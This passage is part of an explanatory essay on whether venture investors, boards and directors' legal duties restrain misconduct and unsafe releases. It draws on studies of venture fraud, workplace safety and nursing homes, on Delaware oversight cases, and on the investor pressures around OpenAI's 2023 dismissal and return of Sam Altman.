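The public record probably makes due diligence look worse than it is, because frauds that investors miss make the news, while few people hear about a dangerous company that runs out of money after investors turn it down. Radical Ventures, a Canadian fund, has declined to invest in certain start-ups because of AI safety risks, according to The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool*. The fund also released a tool to help other investors think through such risks, but the tool doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

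Due diligence can also change companies that never get the money. In *Failed Venture Capital Fundraising Campaigns and Startup Growth*, González-Uribe, Klingler-Vidra and colleagues (2022) studied nearly 2,000 start-ups that applied to a British seed fund. The fund assigned reviewers at random, so applicants were selected for due diligence partly by chance. Among applicants that didn't get funding, those that had gone through due diligence grew faster over the next two years but were less likely to stay in business. Founders seem to have learned about more advanced website technology during the process and then adopted it.

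Nobody has shown a similar effect on safety. But if AI companies expected investors to ask about it, some might give someone the authority to halt a launch and have outsiders test the model before the first meeting.

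## Do investors with board seats prevent misconduct?

Once a fund has invested, its partners can look beyond the company's data room by visiting and talking to staff. If they have a board seat, they can also vote on who runs the company. It is hard to measure whether this changes how companies behave, because funds choose which companies to back. A company that does well under venture investors might have done just as well without them.

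### What happens when investors can visit more easily

*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, uses new airline routes to separate the effect of investors' supervision from their skill at picking companies. If supervision matters, a company should do better when its investors can reach it more easily. A new route shortens the journey after the fund has picked the company, so better picking can't explain any improvement.

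One example is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City whose investor, Flagship Ventures, was in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The fastest trip between them included a stop in Chicago until Delta introduced a direct flight in 1988. The study compares the change in Anesta's patents after 1988 with the change at companies whose investors had not gained a faster route. It also accounts for local booms in either city, which could increase both flights and patents.

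The data cover 22,986 companies between 1977 and 2006. New routes shortened the journey for 1,131 pairs of funds and companies, by an average of 126 minutes per round trip. These companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by 1.0 percentage point, and their chance of either going public or being bought for a substantial sum rose by 1.4 points. These gains came from saving about two hours of travel, so the full effect of an attentive investor may be much larger.

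The gains appeared only when the new route connected a company to its lead investor, who usually does most of the supervising. A faster route to one of the other investors made no detectable difference. Companies also didn't start improving before the new flights began, so it's unlikely that airlines added the routes because the companies were already doing well. Bernstein and his co-authors couldn't observe the visits, but 86% of the 306 venture capitalists they surveyed agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies.

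None of these outcomes measures safety. An investor who visits more often might notice that a company is cutting corners on testing, or might urge it to launch sooner, and either kind of visit could lead to more patents and a quicker sale. The gains also took one to two years to appear, which suggests that investors mostly influence a company's general direction.

Investors also seem to supervise more closely when a company's leadership changes. *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms* (Lerner, 1995) found that venture capitalists' presence on boards increases around the time a company changes its chief executive, while the number of other outside directors stays the same. This fits the idea that venture capitalists step in when a company needs more oversight, but slow sales could create that need as easily as misconduct.

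Both studies mostly describe the years before investors gave up control of so many boards.

### Fraud at companies with venture investors

Fraud is a more direct test of whether investors prevent misconduct. The newest version of *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers alleged fraud at 654 American start-ups with venture capital. The first version, from February 2026, covered 614. The study includes a company if a regulator, prosecutor or private party accused it or its founder of fraud in a lawsuit, or if credible news reports did. Courts dismissed some of the accusations, so not every case is a proven fraud.

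One case is Frank, a student finance company that JPMorgan agreed to buy for $175 million. The bank said Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, had claimed about 4.25 million users when the real number was closer to 300,000. In 2025 a court sentenced Javice to more than seven years in prison.

In the first version, only 1.85% of start-ups that had raised at least $10 million faced such accusations. But the share committing fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the rate fell among companies owned by private equity funds and was flat or falling among listed companies, so stricter enforcement probably doesn't explain the increase.

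Dyck and colleagues then asked whether companies with venture capital commit more fraud than others. They compared companies that had just listed on a stock exchange, where fraud is easier to detect. Excluding suits that courts dismissed, shareholders brought class actions covering the first two years after listing against 8.6% of companies with venture capital and 3.4% of the others. After adjusting for industry, year, size and growth, the gap was 4.4 percentage points.

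That gap is 54% of the average rate for all companies in the comparison, and the first version's abstract describes venture-backed companies as 54% more likely to face fraud charges. The gap would be a larger percentage of the rate for companies without venture capital, because their rate is below the average. The gap was clear between 2013 and 2023 but not statistically significant in the previous decade.

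### Who controls the board

If investors restrain founders, fraud should be rarer where investors have more control. Dyck and colleagues tested this by following 78,852 venture-backed companies from their founding. Companies with founder-controlled boards were 88% more likely to start a fraud than companies where investors controlled the board or shared control.

The risk was small in either case, because a fraud began in only 0.067% of the company-years studied. Since founders controlled about half of the boards, an increase of 88% means roughly nine new frauds a year per 10,000 companies instead of five. Where investors owned 10% more, the likelihood of fraud was also lower, by 22% of the average.

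A founder with enough power can remove directors who object. A lawsuit accused Ryan Breslow, the founder of the payments company Bolt, of borrowing $30 million against company assets, failing to repay it and removing directors who tried to protect the company. The parties settled in 2024 on terms that included repayment of the debt.

Adding investors doesn't necessarily add supervision. For a company with the average of 3.8 investors, one more went with an 8.4% higher likelihood of fraud. The estimate depends on the logarithm of the number of investors:

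(ln 4.8 − ln 3.8) × 0.024 / 0.067 ≈ 8.4%

Here 0.024 is the estimated effect and 0.067 is the average rate at which frauds begin, both in percentage points. Because of the logarithm, each further investor has a smaller effect than the one before. For a company that already has ten, an eleventh adds about 3.4% to that rate.

Fraud was also more likely when a larger share of a company's investors were mutual funds, hedge funds, wealthy individuals or others who usually supervise less than independent VC funds. Dyck and his co-authors explain in ECGI's *Venture Capital Has a Fraud Problem* that when a company has many investors, monitoring becomes "everyone's job and no one's job". Bernstein and his co-authors' finding about lead investors also suggests that one attentive investor does more than several passive ones.

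The revised version's abstract no longer includes the 54% and 88% figures, but still reports that newly listed companies with venture capital are more likely to face fraud charges, and that fraud is more common where founders have favourable contracts or the cap table is complicated. It also reports that these arrangements predict fraud better than founders' personal traits do. In the first version, they had 5.6 times the explanatory power of traits such as age, education and experience.

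### What if nobody finds the fraud?

Researchers can only count fraud that somebody discovers. Suppose 2% of companies in each of two groups commit fraud, but half of the frauds in the first group are discovered and only a quarter in the second. The first group will appear to commit fraud twice as often. If investors who control a board tend to settle matters quietly, while investors without control have to sue, comparing the two groups will make founder-controlled companies look worse than they are.

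To try to reduce this problem, Dyck and colleagues included dismissed suits and news reports, which makes their count depend less on which cases regulators pursue. They also predicted when a fraud began instead of when someone discovered it, and adjusted for age, industry, size and valuation, which affect how much attention a company attracts.

Another test compared each company with itself at different times, so the results couldn't be distorted by some companies' frauds always being easier to detect than others'. The main results held up. They also held up among newly listed venture-backed companies, all of which face close scrutiny. In that group, companies whose founders controlled the board in the year before listing were 42% more likely to face a class action, and companies that listed with a class of shares giving insiders extra votes were 80% more likely to face one.

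These tests make it less likely that detection explains the whole pattern, but they don't prove that founder control causes fraud. Dyck and colleagues call this part of their analysis correlational. A founder who plans to deceive people may bargain harder for control. Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effect of a founder's lasting character, but not the effect of other things that change along with founder control. For example, a start-up that suddenly becomes popular may give its founder more control, take on more investors and face higher expectations in the same year.

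The best evidence about causes comes from hot markets, where many investors compete for the same deals. Start-ups that first raised venture capital when valuations in their industry were one standard deviation higher were 27% more likely, relative to the average, to commit fraud later. This could be because promising but risky industries attract both money and dishonest founders. To check, Dyck and colleagues looked at money flowing into buyout funds, which mostly buy established companies. Pension funds and other large investors often put money into buyout and venture funds together, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds may also have more to spend, for reasons unrelated to any start-up's honesty. When the researchers used only this variation, they found an effect of 139%.

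That estimate assumes that the extra money affects fraud only through the venture capital market. If so, a surplus of money makes fraud more likely, though it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from weaker boards and how much from hurried due diligence or unrealistic targets. Many AI companies have raised money in a market with such a surplus.

### How investors can both cause and prevent fraud

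Fraud is more common among newly listed companies with venture capital, but less common where venture investors control the board. Both can be true because a company can raise venture capital without giving investors control. A likely explanation is that taking investors' money creates pressure to exaggerate, while investors' control limits how far a founder can go.

High valuations put pressure on founders to show the growth that investors paid for. The first version of *Venture Fraud* reports that a 10% higher valuation was associated with a 28% higher likelihood of fraud, compared with 2.4% for a 10% increase in the money raised. Part of the link with valuation may be due to better detection, since highly valued companies attract more attention.

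Contracts can add to the pressure, because venture investors' preferred stock gets paid first if someone buys the company. Suppose investors put in $50 million and are entitled to the first $100 million from a sale. The founders get nothing whether the company sells for $60 million or $90 million, so they have little to lose by lying if it gives them a chance of selling for $200 million. When the share of money raised on terms that pay investors back more than they put in before others get anything rose by ten percentage points, the likelihood of fraud rose by 15%.

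The timing also fits this explanation. The airline study ends in 2006, when investors still controlled many boards, and the fraud gap among newly listed companies became clear only after 2012. Companies could have kept the growth targets that came with venture capital while losing much of the supervision. This would also fit Broughman and Wansley's model, in which funds knowingly accept weaker supervision for a chance at an enormous success.

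Accusations of misconduct don't seem to deter investors. Dyck and colleagues matched accused founders with similar founders who had not been accused and followed both groups for six years. The accused founders started about as many new companies with venture capital as the others did. If future investors are this forgiving, a company's own board matters more for preventing misconduct.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* explains that Delaware's business court and the federal appeals court in New York hold a venture fund liable for a start-up's wrongdoing only if the fund actually controls the start-up or takes part in the wrongdoing. This gives a fund with control more reason to prevent misconduct, but it also gives a fund that wants to avoid lawsuits a reason not to take control of the board.

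### How Uber's investors removed its founder

Uber shows what investors can do even when the founder has most of the power. On June 20, 2017, five of the ride-hailing company's major investors, led by the venture firm Benchmark, demanded that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign immediately, and he did so within hours. The five investors couldn't dismiss him themselves, because they had only about 40% of the votes, and Kalanick and his allies had shares with extra votes. But they could oppose him publicly and make it harder for Uber to raise money after it had lost billions of dollars the year before.

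The investors acted four months after Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber and of managers who ignored her complaints. In those months, Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber over stolen self-driving technology, and *The New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to show fake versions of its app to officials trying to enforce local rules. By the time Kalanick resigned, Uber had been using Greyball for about three years.

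Benchmark had owned shares in Uber since 2011, and one of its partners, Bill Gurley, sat on the board. In June 2016, investors agreed to let Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, appoint three more directors. Benchmark sued him in August 2017, claiming that he had hidden serious misconduct from investors and that it would never have agreed if it had known. Kalanick denied this, and Benchmark dropped the suit after the Japanese investor SoftBank bought a large stake in Uber. Benchmark's account implies that it missed serious misconduct despite having a partner on the board for years, while Kalanick's implies that investors knew enough to act earlier and gave him more power instead.

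Other investors had tried to act sooner. Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein, who had backed Uber since 2010, wrote in an open letter in February 2017 that they had spent years trying privately to improve its culture, without success. They owned too little of the company to force a change.

Evading officials had also helped Uber grow, which made its shares more valuable. Investors forced Kalanick out only after the scandals began to threaten Uber's business and its plans to go public. They acted in time to protect most of their investment, but not to protect the staff who had already been harassed.

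Replacing Uber's chief executive did not make all of its products safe. In March 2018, nine months after Kalanick left, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had failed to watch the road, and criticised the self-driving unit's inadequate safety culture. The investors had replaced Kalanick, but they hadn't taken over decisions about which cars were ready for public roads.

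### Would the same control stop a dangerous release?

Investors have a strong reason to prevent fraud because they are usually the victims. *Venture Fraud* reports that investors were among the victims in 89% of the SEC's cases, while the general public was among them in only 6.5%. In the Justice Department's cases, the figures were 69% and 22%. So in most cases where investors who control a board appear to prevent wrongdoing, they may be protecting themselves. The same directors might vote to release the hospital-hacking model if it would make money for shareholders.

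Dyck and colleagues also left out misconduct that didn't involve allegations of fraud, such as bribery, breaches of labour law and anti-competitive behaviour. Their results therefore can't show whether investors restrain companies that harm outsiders without deceiving anyone. For example, a company that publishes alarming test results and releases its model anyway may not have committed fraud.

The evidence applies best when a chief executive misleads the board about safety. Suppose the hospital-hacking model fails its tests and the chief executive tells the directors that it passed. Investors are then using false information to make decisions about their own money, as they were at Frank. A board that the chief executive doesn't control would be freer to ask for the original results and to dismiss whoever lied.

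Directors can't challenge a false report if all their information comes from the person who wrote it. The University of St. Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down*, which draws on a study of Theranos, recommends that boards and investors have independent access to employees and technical evidence, and that staff be able to raise concerns without going through the founder. At an AI developer, for example, the head of safety testing could report directly to the board.

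Directors could still have too little time to act before a launch. The frauds in the SEC's cases lasted 28 months on average, long enough for a board that meets every three months to meet nine times. If a launch is three weeks away, the board may not meet before it unless someone calls a special meeting.

Dyck and colleagues wouldn't classify the board in the hospital-hacking example as founder-controlled, because the founders hold fewer than half the seats. But if the independent directors expect the release to be profitable, the founders may not need to hide anything from them.

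## Do owners and boards make companies safer where products or workplaces can kill?

Fraud mostly hurts investors, so it is weak evidence of how owners behave when other people bear the harm. Nobody has measured how ownership affects dangerous AI releases. The nearest evidence comes from nursing homes, factories, mines and chemical plants, where researchers can count deaths, injuries and pounds of toxic waste.

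Some of the best studies are of private equity funds, which have the control over companies that venture funds often lack. A private equity fund typically buys a whole company, largely with borrowed money, chooses its board and tries to sell it at a profit within several years.

### Deaths in nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them. The study includes 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and counts deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

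The death rate at homes that funds bought rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, compared with other homes over the same years. But the homes that funds bought also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distances from each patient's address to the nearest fund-owned home and the nearest other home. People usually choose a home nearby, so living closer to a fund-owned home makes a patient more likely to go there but shouldn't otherwise affect the patient's health. Among the half of patients who lived relatively close to a fund-owned home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the other half. The two halves were almost identical in age, sex and other characteristics.

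Using only these differences in distance, the researchers estimated that going to a home owned by private equity raised the risk of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. That implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

After a buyout, nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient. The death rate rose by about 14% among lower-risk patients and 8% among higher-risk ones, perhaps because healthier patients depend more on everyday attention than on medical care. Interest payments more than tripled.

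The 11% estimate comes from patients who chose a home because it was close. These patients may be less able than others to find a good home. A further analysis gave a similar figure for the average patient, though some patients did slightly better under private equity. The funds also didn't choose homes at random, so the result may not apply to homes they didn't buy.

### Injuries at companies that private equity bought

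Factory and shop workers seem to have done better. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) examined buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that no fund had bought, and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after. Relative to the matched workplaces, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%. At an average-sized workplace, that meant three or four fewer injuries a year.

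Companies could have achieved this by reporting fewer of their injuries. But government inspectors who arrived without notice also became less likely to find violations, and their chance of finding a serious one fell by 22% to 29%.

The fall in injuries had no clear link with changes to the board, such as the fund adding its own executives, and it was smaller where the chief executive was replaced. In interviews with Cohn and colleagues, managers mentioned closer monitoring and more data, sometimes including safety data. The information owners ask for may therefore matter more than the number of board seats they hold.

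The main weakness is again that funds may have chosen companies that were about to improve anyway. Buyouts of companies that were already private showed no clear change in injuries. Buyouts may reduce injuries by freeing listed companies from pressure for quick profits, since injuries fell most at companies that showed signs of such pressure.

Studies disagree about whether being listed on the stock market makes companies' workplaces more dangerous. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety at American coal mines worsened under listed owners, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. Liang, Qi and colleagues compared similar listed and private companies across a wider range of businesses (City University of Hong Kong, *Building a Safer Future*). They found the private companies more dangerous, according to *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*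 (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021). Coal may be unusual, or listing may matter less than how hard a particular owner pushes for output.

### Is a company with more money safer?

Safety costs money now and pays off slowly, so a company short of cash may cut it first. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) tested this with injury records from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher.

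Badly run companies might have both more debt and more injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday, the financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. For each event, they compared affected companies with similar unaffected ones. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8% to 12%. They can't rule out other differences between the companies, but any such difference would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

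Pressure from lenders can have the same effect as a lack of cash. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries increase after a company breaks the terms of a loan, which gives its lenders power over how it spends money. The lenders monitor the company closely, but their goal is to be repaid.

But more money doesn't always make companies safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines, where world prices affect both how much cash a mine has and how much it loses by slowing down. High metal prices substantially increased injuries and safety violations. When a mine got more cash but the value of its output didn't change, injuries fell.

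An AI developer in a boom is like a mine when metal prices are high. The company from the hospital-hacking example can easily afford three more months of testing, but a rival is about to launch, so the delay could cost it far more than the testing.

### When owners don't have to pay for the damage

Shavell's model predicts that owners will take too little care when the most they can lose is less than what they would owe. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found evidence of this in industrial pollution. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company must pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's site only if the parent helped run the site. Before then, courts in some parts of the country had made parents pay more often, while courts elsewhere already used a narrow rule.

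Akey and Appel compared plants in the two kinds of area, including plants with the same parent company and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer of the production changes that reduce pollution, but didn't produce noticeably more goods. The increase in toxic releases was concentrated in subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter.

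The study measures waste rather than illness, and it covers parent companies, which can control a subsidiary far more directly than a venture fund can control a start-up. But it isolates the effect of liability better than most research does, because the law changed while the owners stayed the same.

Owners who care about pollution can also push companies to reduce it. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that companies cut their toxic releases after activist investors targeted them. The companies spent more on pollution controls and responded to the activists' specific demands. However, activists choose their targets and may prefer companies that are likely to give in.

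### Why workers gained and patients lost

The same kind of owner was associated with fewer injuries among workers but more deaths among patients. One likely reason is that a worker's injury can cost a company more than a patient's death. American employers have to insure their workers against injury, and the insurance pays whether or not the employer was at fault. Shen and colleagues explain that a bad record can raise the employer's premiums. A nursing home loses little money when a patient dies sooner than expected, and on average it gets 75% of its revenue from the government. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly at homes that depended more than average on Medicare.

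Customers' ability to judge quality probably matters too. Bernstein and Sheen, cited by Cohn and colleagues, found that restaurants' hygiene ratings improved after private equity firms bought their parent companies. Diners can read a rating and eat somewhere else, but nursing home patients are often ill or confused, and earlier research found that they and their families respond weakly or not at all to published ratings.

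The regulator's role is harder to judge. Surprise inspections and fines give a factory's owner a reason to fix hazards, but the deaths in nursing homes happened despite inspections. Regulators may need to check whatever owners are tempted to cut, such as the hours that assistants spend with patients. None of these studies varies all three factors while holding everything else constant, so this explanation is plausible but rests on only a few industries.

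On this reading, the model used to hack a hospital looks more like the nursing homes and chemical plants than like the factories. The hospital's patients aren't the developer's customers, can't examine the model, and may never find out which model the attackers used.

This evidence is also less useful for AI because it comes from injuries, which are common enough to study but are mostly sprains, cuts, falls and the like. A company can reduce those without becoming any less likely to have a disaster. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on ordinary injuries before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel later concluded that BP had relied too much on that record when judging the risk of explosions. An AI developer could likewise reduce its model's everyday errors and still release a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

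### What the law expects directors to watch

Even if owners don't care about a danger, the law may require directors to look for it. In Delaware this duty is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about such problems reaches them.

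Under today's test, shareholders can win by showing either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor its reports (Mondaq, *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*). *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025) adds a related claim against directors who approve a plan to make money by breaking the law.

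All these claims require bad faith. Directors must have known they were failing in their duty, and even gross negligence isn't enough, as CLS Blue Sky Blog explains. Directors rarely put bad faith in writing, so courts infer it from the circumstances. According to Shapira, judges look at how central the risk was to the company, how clear the warnings were and how closely those warnings matched what later went wrong.

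### Blue Bell and Boeing

For two decades these claims almost always failed. That began to change with Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company whose ice cream caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, in 2015. Three people died, and Blue Bell had to recall everything it sold and lay off more than a third of its staff.

Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular process that required managers to report on food safety, according to a shareholder's complaint described by CLS Blue Sky Blog. Managers had received reports of contamination but not passed them on. The directors replied that Blue Bell had followed food safety regulations and that managers had regularly discussed operations with them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. The court reasoned that safe food was "mission critical" for a company that made only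 ice cream, so the board had to make an effort to monitor it. The case settled in 2020 for $60 million, which went to Blue Bell.

Boeing's board faced a similar suit after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors didn't discuss it regularly, and employees had no established way to bring safety complaints to the board. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the board treated it mainly as a publicity and legal problem, and the aircraft kept flying. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed both kinds of claim: that the board had no system for monitoring safety, and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash.

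*Max Oversight Duties* (Shapira 2022) describes the Boeing case as part of a new period in which courts examine boards' efforts more closely. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns. Both cases settled before trial, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

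Shareholders sued Boeing's directors again after a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. This time the board had been receiving regular safety reports, and 95 pages of the complaint covered warnings in those reports. The court dismissed the case in August 2026, reasoning that the reports showed directors doing their job, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). The board had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

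Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains how narrow the definition of a red flag has become. A warning must point to a coming disaster so clearly that the need to act is evident, directors must consciously ignore it, and it must be closely connected to the harm. Keeping production targets while knowing about general safety risks isn't enough to show bad faith.

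### Could a board approve a dangerous AI release after a warning?

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). So the answer has to come from cases about other dangers.

Suppose first that the hospital-hacking developer's board never arranged to receive test results. This looks like Blue Bell, and shareholders would have a reasonable claim if safety counts as mission critical for an AI developer. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that it plausibly does for a company that depends on self-improving AI, but notes that Delaware judges haven't automatically extended that standard from food and aircraft to software.

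Now suppose the head of testing tells the board exactly what the model can do. The directors discuss it for two hours, ask for some extra filters and vote to release the model in three weeks. The warning is much more specific than the general risks in the second Boeing case, so it could count as a red flag, but the directors can say they responded to it. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which is about boards that use AI to monitor their companies, Matera (2026) says courts ask whether directors made a sustained effort in good faith, not whether the algorithm was good. A court that took the same approach here wouldn't ask whether the filters were strong enough.

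Responding to a warning isn't always a defence. National Law Review describes *Brewer v. Turner*, in which a bank's former deputy general counsel warned the board of its parent company that some overdraft fees broke federal rules. The board investigated, but allegedly let the practice continue while it looked for ways to replace the income. The court let the claim proceed. That warning was about something illegal, though, and releasing a dangerous AI model may be legal.

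Lawyers disagree about how much directors' liability for poor oversight should depend on whether a law was broken. In 2022 a court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, brought after hackers used the company's software to break into federal agencies. Stanford Law School reads the case to mean that directors aren't liable for failing to monitor a business risk unless they broke the law or ignored red flags in bad faith. Shapira argues in *Mission Critical ESG* that liability should depend on whether the risk is critical to the company's success, even if no law covers it. A developer that broke a safety statute, such as California's law on frontier models, would be in a weaker position on either view.

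The developer could also blame the attackers. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, describes a recent ruling that oversight duties cover a company's own compliance, not the detection of misconduct by outsiders. Shareholders would reply that the company chose to release the model, but no court has decided the question.

So the duty does more to make directors learn about a danger than to make them stop it. A board that gets thorough safety reports, perhaps through a safety committee like those at some AI companies, may be harder to sue for a bad decision than one that gets none.

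### Who sues, and when

Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, to recover what the company lost, so the settlements went to Blue Bell and Boeing, and the families of people who died had to bring their own claims. If the hospital-hacking model kills patients but earns its developer more than it costs, it is unclear what the directors would owe. Shapira treats how to calculate damages as an open question when a company has profited from evading regulations.

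At a private developer, the shareholder best able to pay for a lawsuit may be the venture fund whose partner voted for the release. Employees with shares could sue, but they might lose their jobs or reduce the value of their shares.

The cases also come late. Blue Bell's settlement came five years after the outbreak. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders accused the directors of deliberately disregarding safety rules. They lost their right to pursue the company's claims when another company bought Massey, and a court dismissed the case in 2017. The first trial of an oversight claim against a listed company's director may have been in July 2025, when Meta's shareholders sought $8 billion over users' privacy, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The two sides settled on the second day.

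The threat of a lawsuit might still make people more careful beforehand. Shen and colleagues tested this using a 2009 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court said for the first time that executives who aren't directors owe shareholders the same duties as directors. The case was about the sale of a small bank, not workplace safety. Over the next two years, injuries at workplaces of companies incorporated in Delaware fell 8% to 11% compared with similar workplaces of companies incorporated elsewhere.

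The fall was larger at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, which were the companies for which the ruling changed the most. The ruling came during the financial crisis, which weakens the evidence, although the crisis doesn't seem to have affected the two groups' profits or employment differently. Companies that were short of money improved less.

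## What have investors done when safety cost an AI company money?

Studies of nursing homes, mines and chemical plants can only suggest how investors in AI companies might behave, but a few public disputes since 2023 show what some of these investors have done. The important facts in each dispute are how much money was at stake, what investors knew, what they did and what changed afterwards.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

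On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, and no investor had a seat on it. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified in 2026 that she had joined believing in a structure that could "resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The case also made public many of the emails and texts investors sent during the crisis.

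Microsoft had the most to lose. It had invested $13 billion, and in January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, had projected a return of $92 billion, the technology news site GeekWire reported from the trial. OpenAI capped investors' profits, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had written in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and might not be much of a limit.

By 2022, the need for Microsoft's money had affected OpenAI's priorities. GeekWire reviewed documents from the lawsuit, including notes from that year by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president. She wrote that the goal people cited most inside the company was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach it to keep Microsoft investing.

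OpenAI's directors weren't always told about important releases. When the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, found out from screenshots on social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, and described the launch as a "research preview" of existing technology. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a *New Yorker* report that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman reportedly didn't mention this during many hours of briefings with the board.

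### How investors without votes helped Altman return

Microsoft had a contractual right to block mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, but it had no say in Altman's dismissal. Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was being dismissed. By the next evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to support Altman. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to take on OpenAI's team, matching their pay and the shares they would give up. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

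Thrive Capital, OpenAI's largest investor after Microsoft, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, almost three times its value in April. Thrive hadn't sent the money yet, and it made clear to OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions, according to NDTV. Employees who hoped to sell their shares therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back.

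Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global also pushed for Altman's return. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* that Microsoft would accept his return if the directors resigned and OpenAI changed its governance so that nothing similar could happen again. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that some venture capital firms considered suing the board, though their investment gave them "no actual control".

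The board resisted this pressure over the weekend and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Then nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft's plans made the threat more credible by giving the employees another place to work.

Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped to remove Altman but now signed the employees' letter. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Late on November 21, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a new board. Thrive's share purchase was then set to continue (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman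 Returns*).

The investors probably couldn't have reversed Altman's dismissal without the staff, who might have managed it without them. But everything happened within five days, so it's hard to separate the two groups' effects. According to California Insider, Altman later said the board had the legal power to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

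Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Altman texted Nadella and his colleagues to ask about candidates, and Nadella objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's own suggestions came from a safety background. According to GeekWire, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He also testified that the board could have ignored his advice. The board later appointed one of his suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation.

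During the crisis, Nadella said that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes", according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft then got an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it follow meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in OpenAI's direction, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

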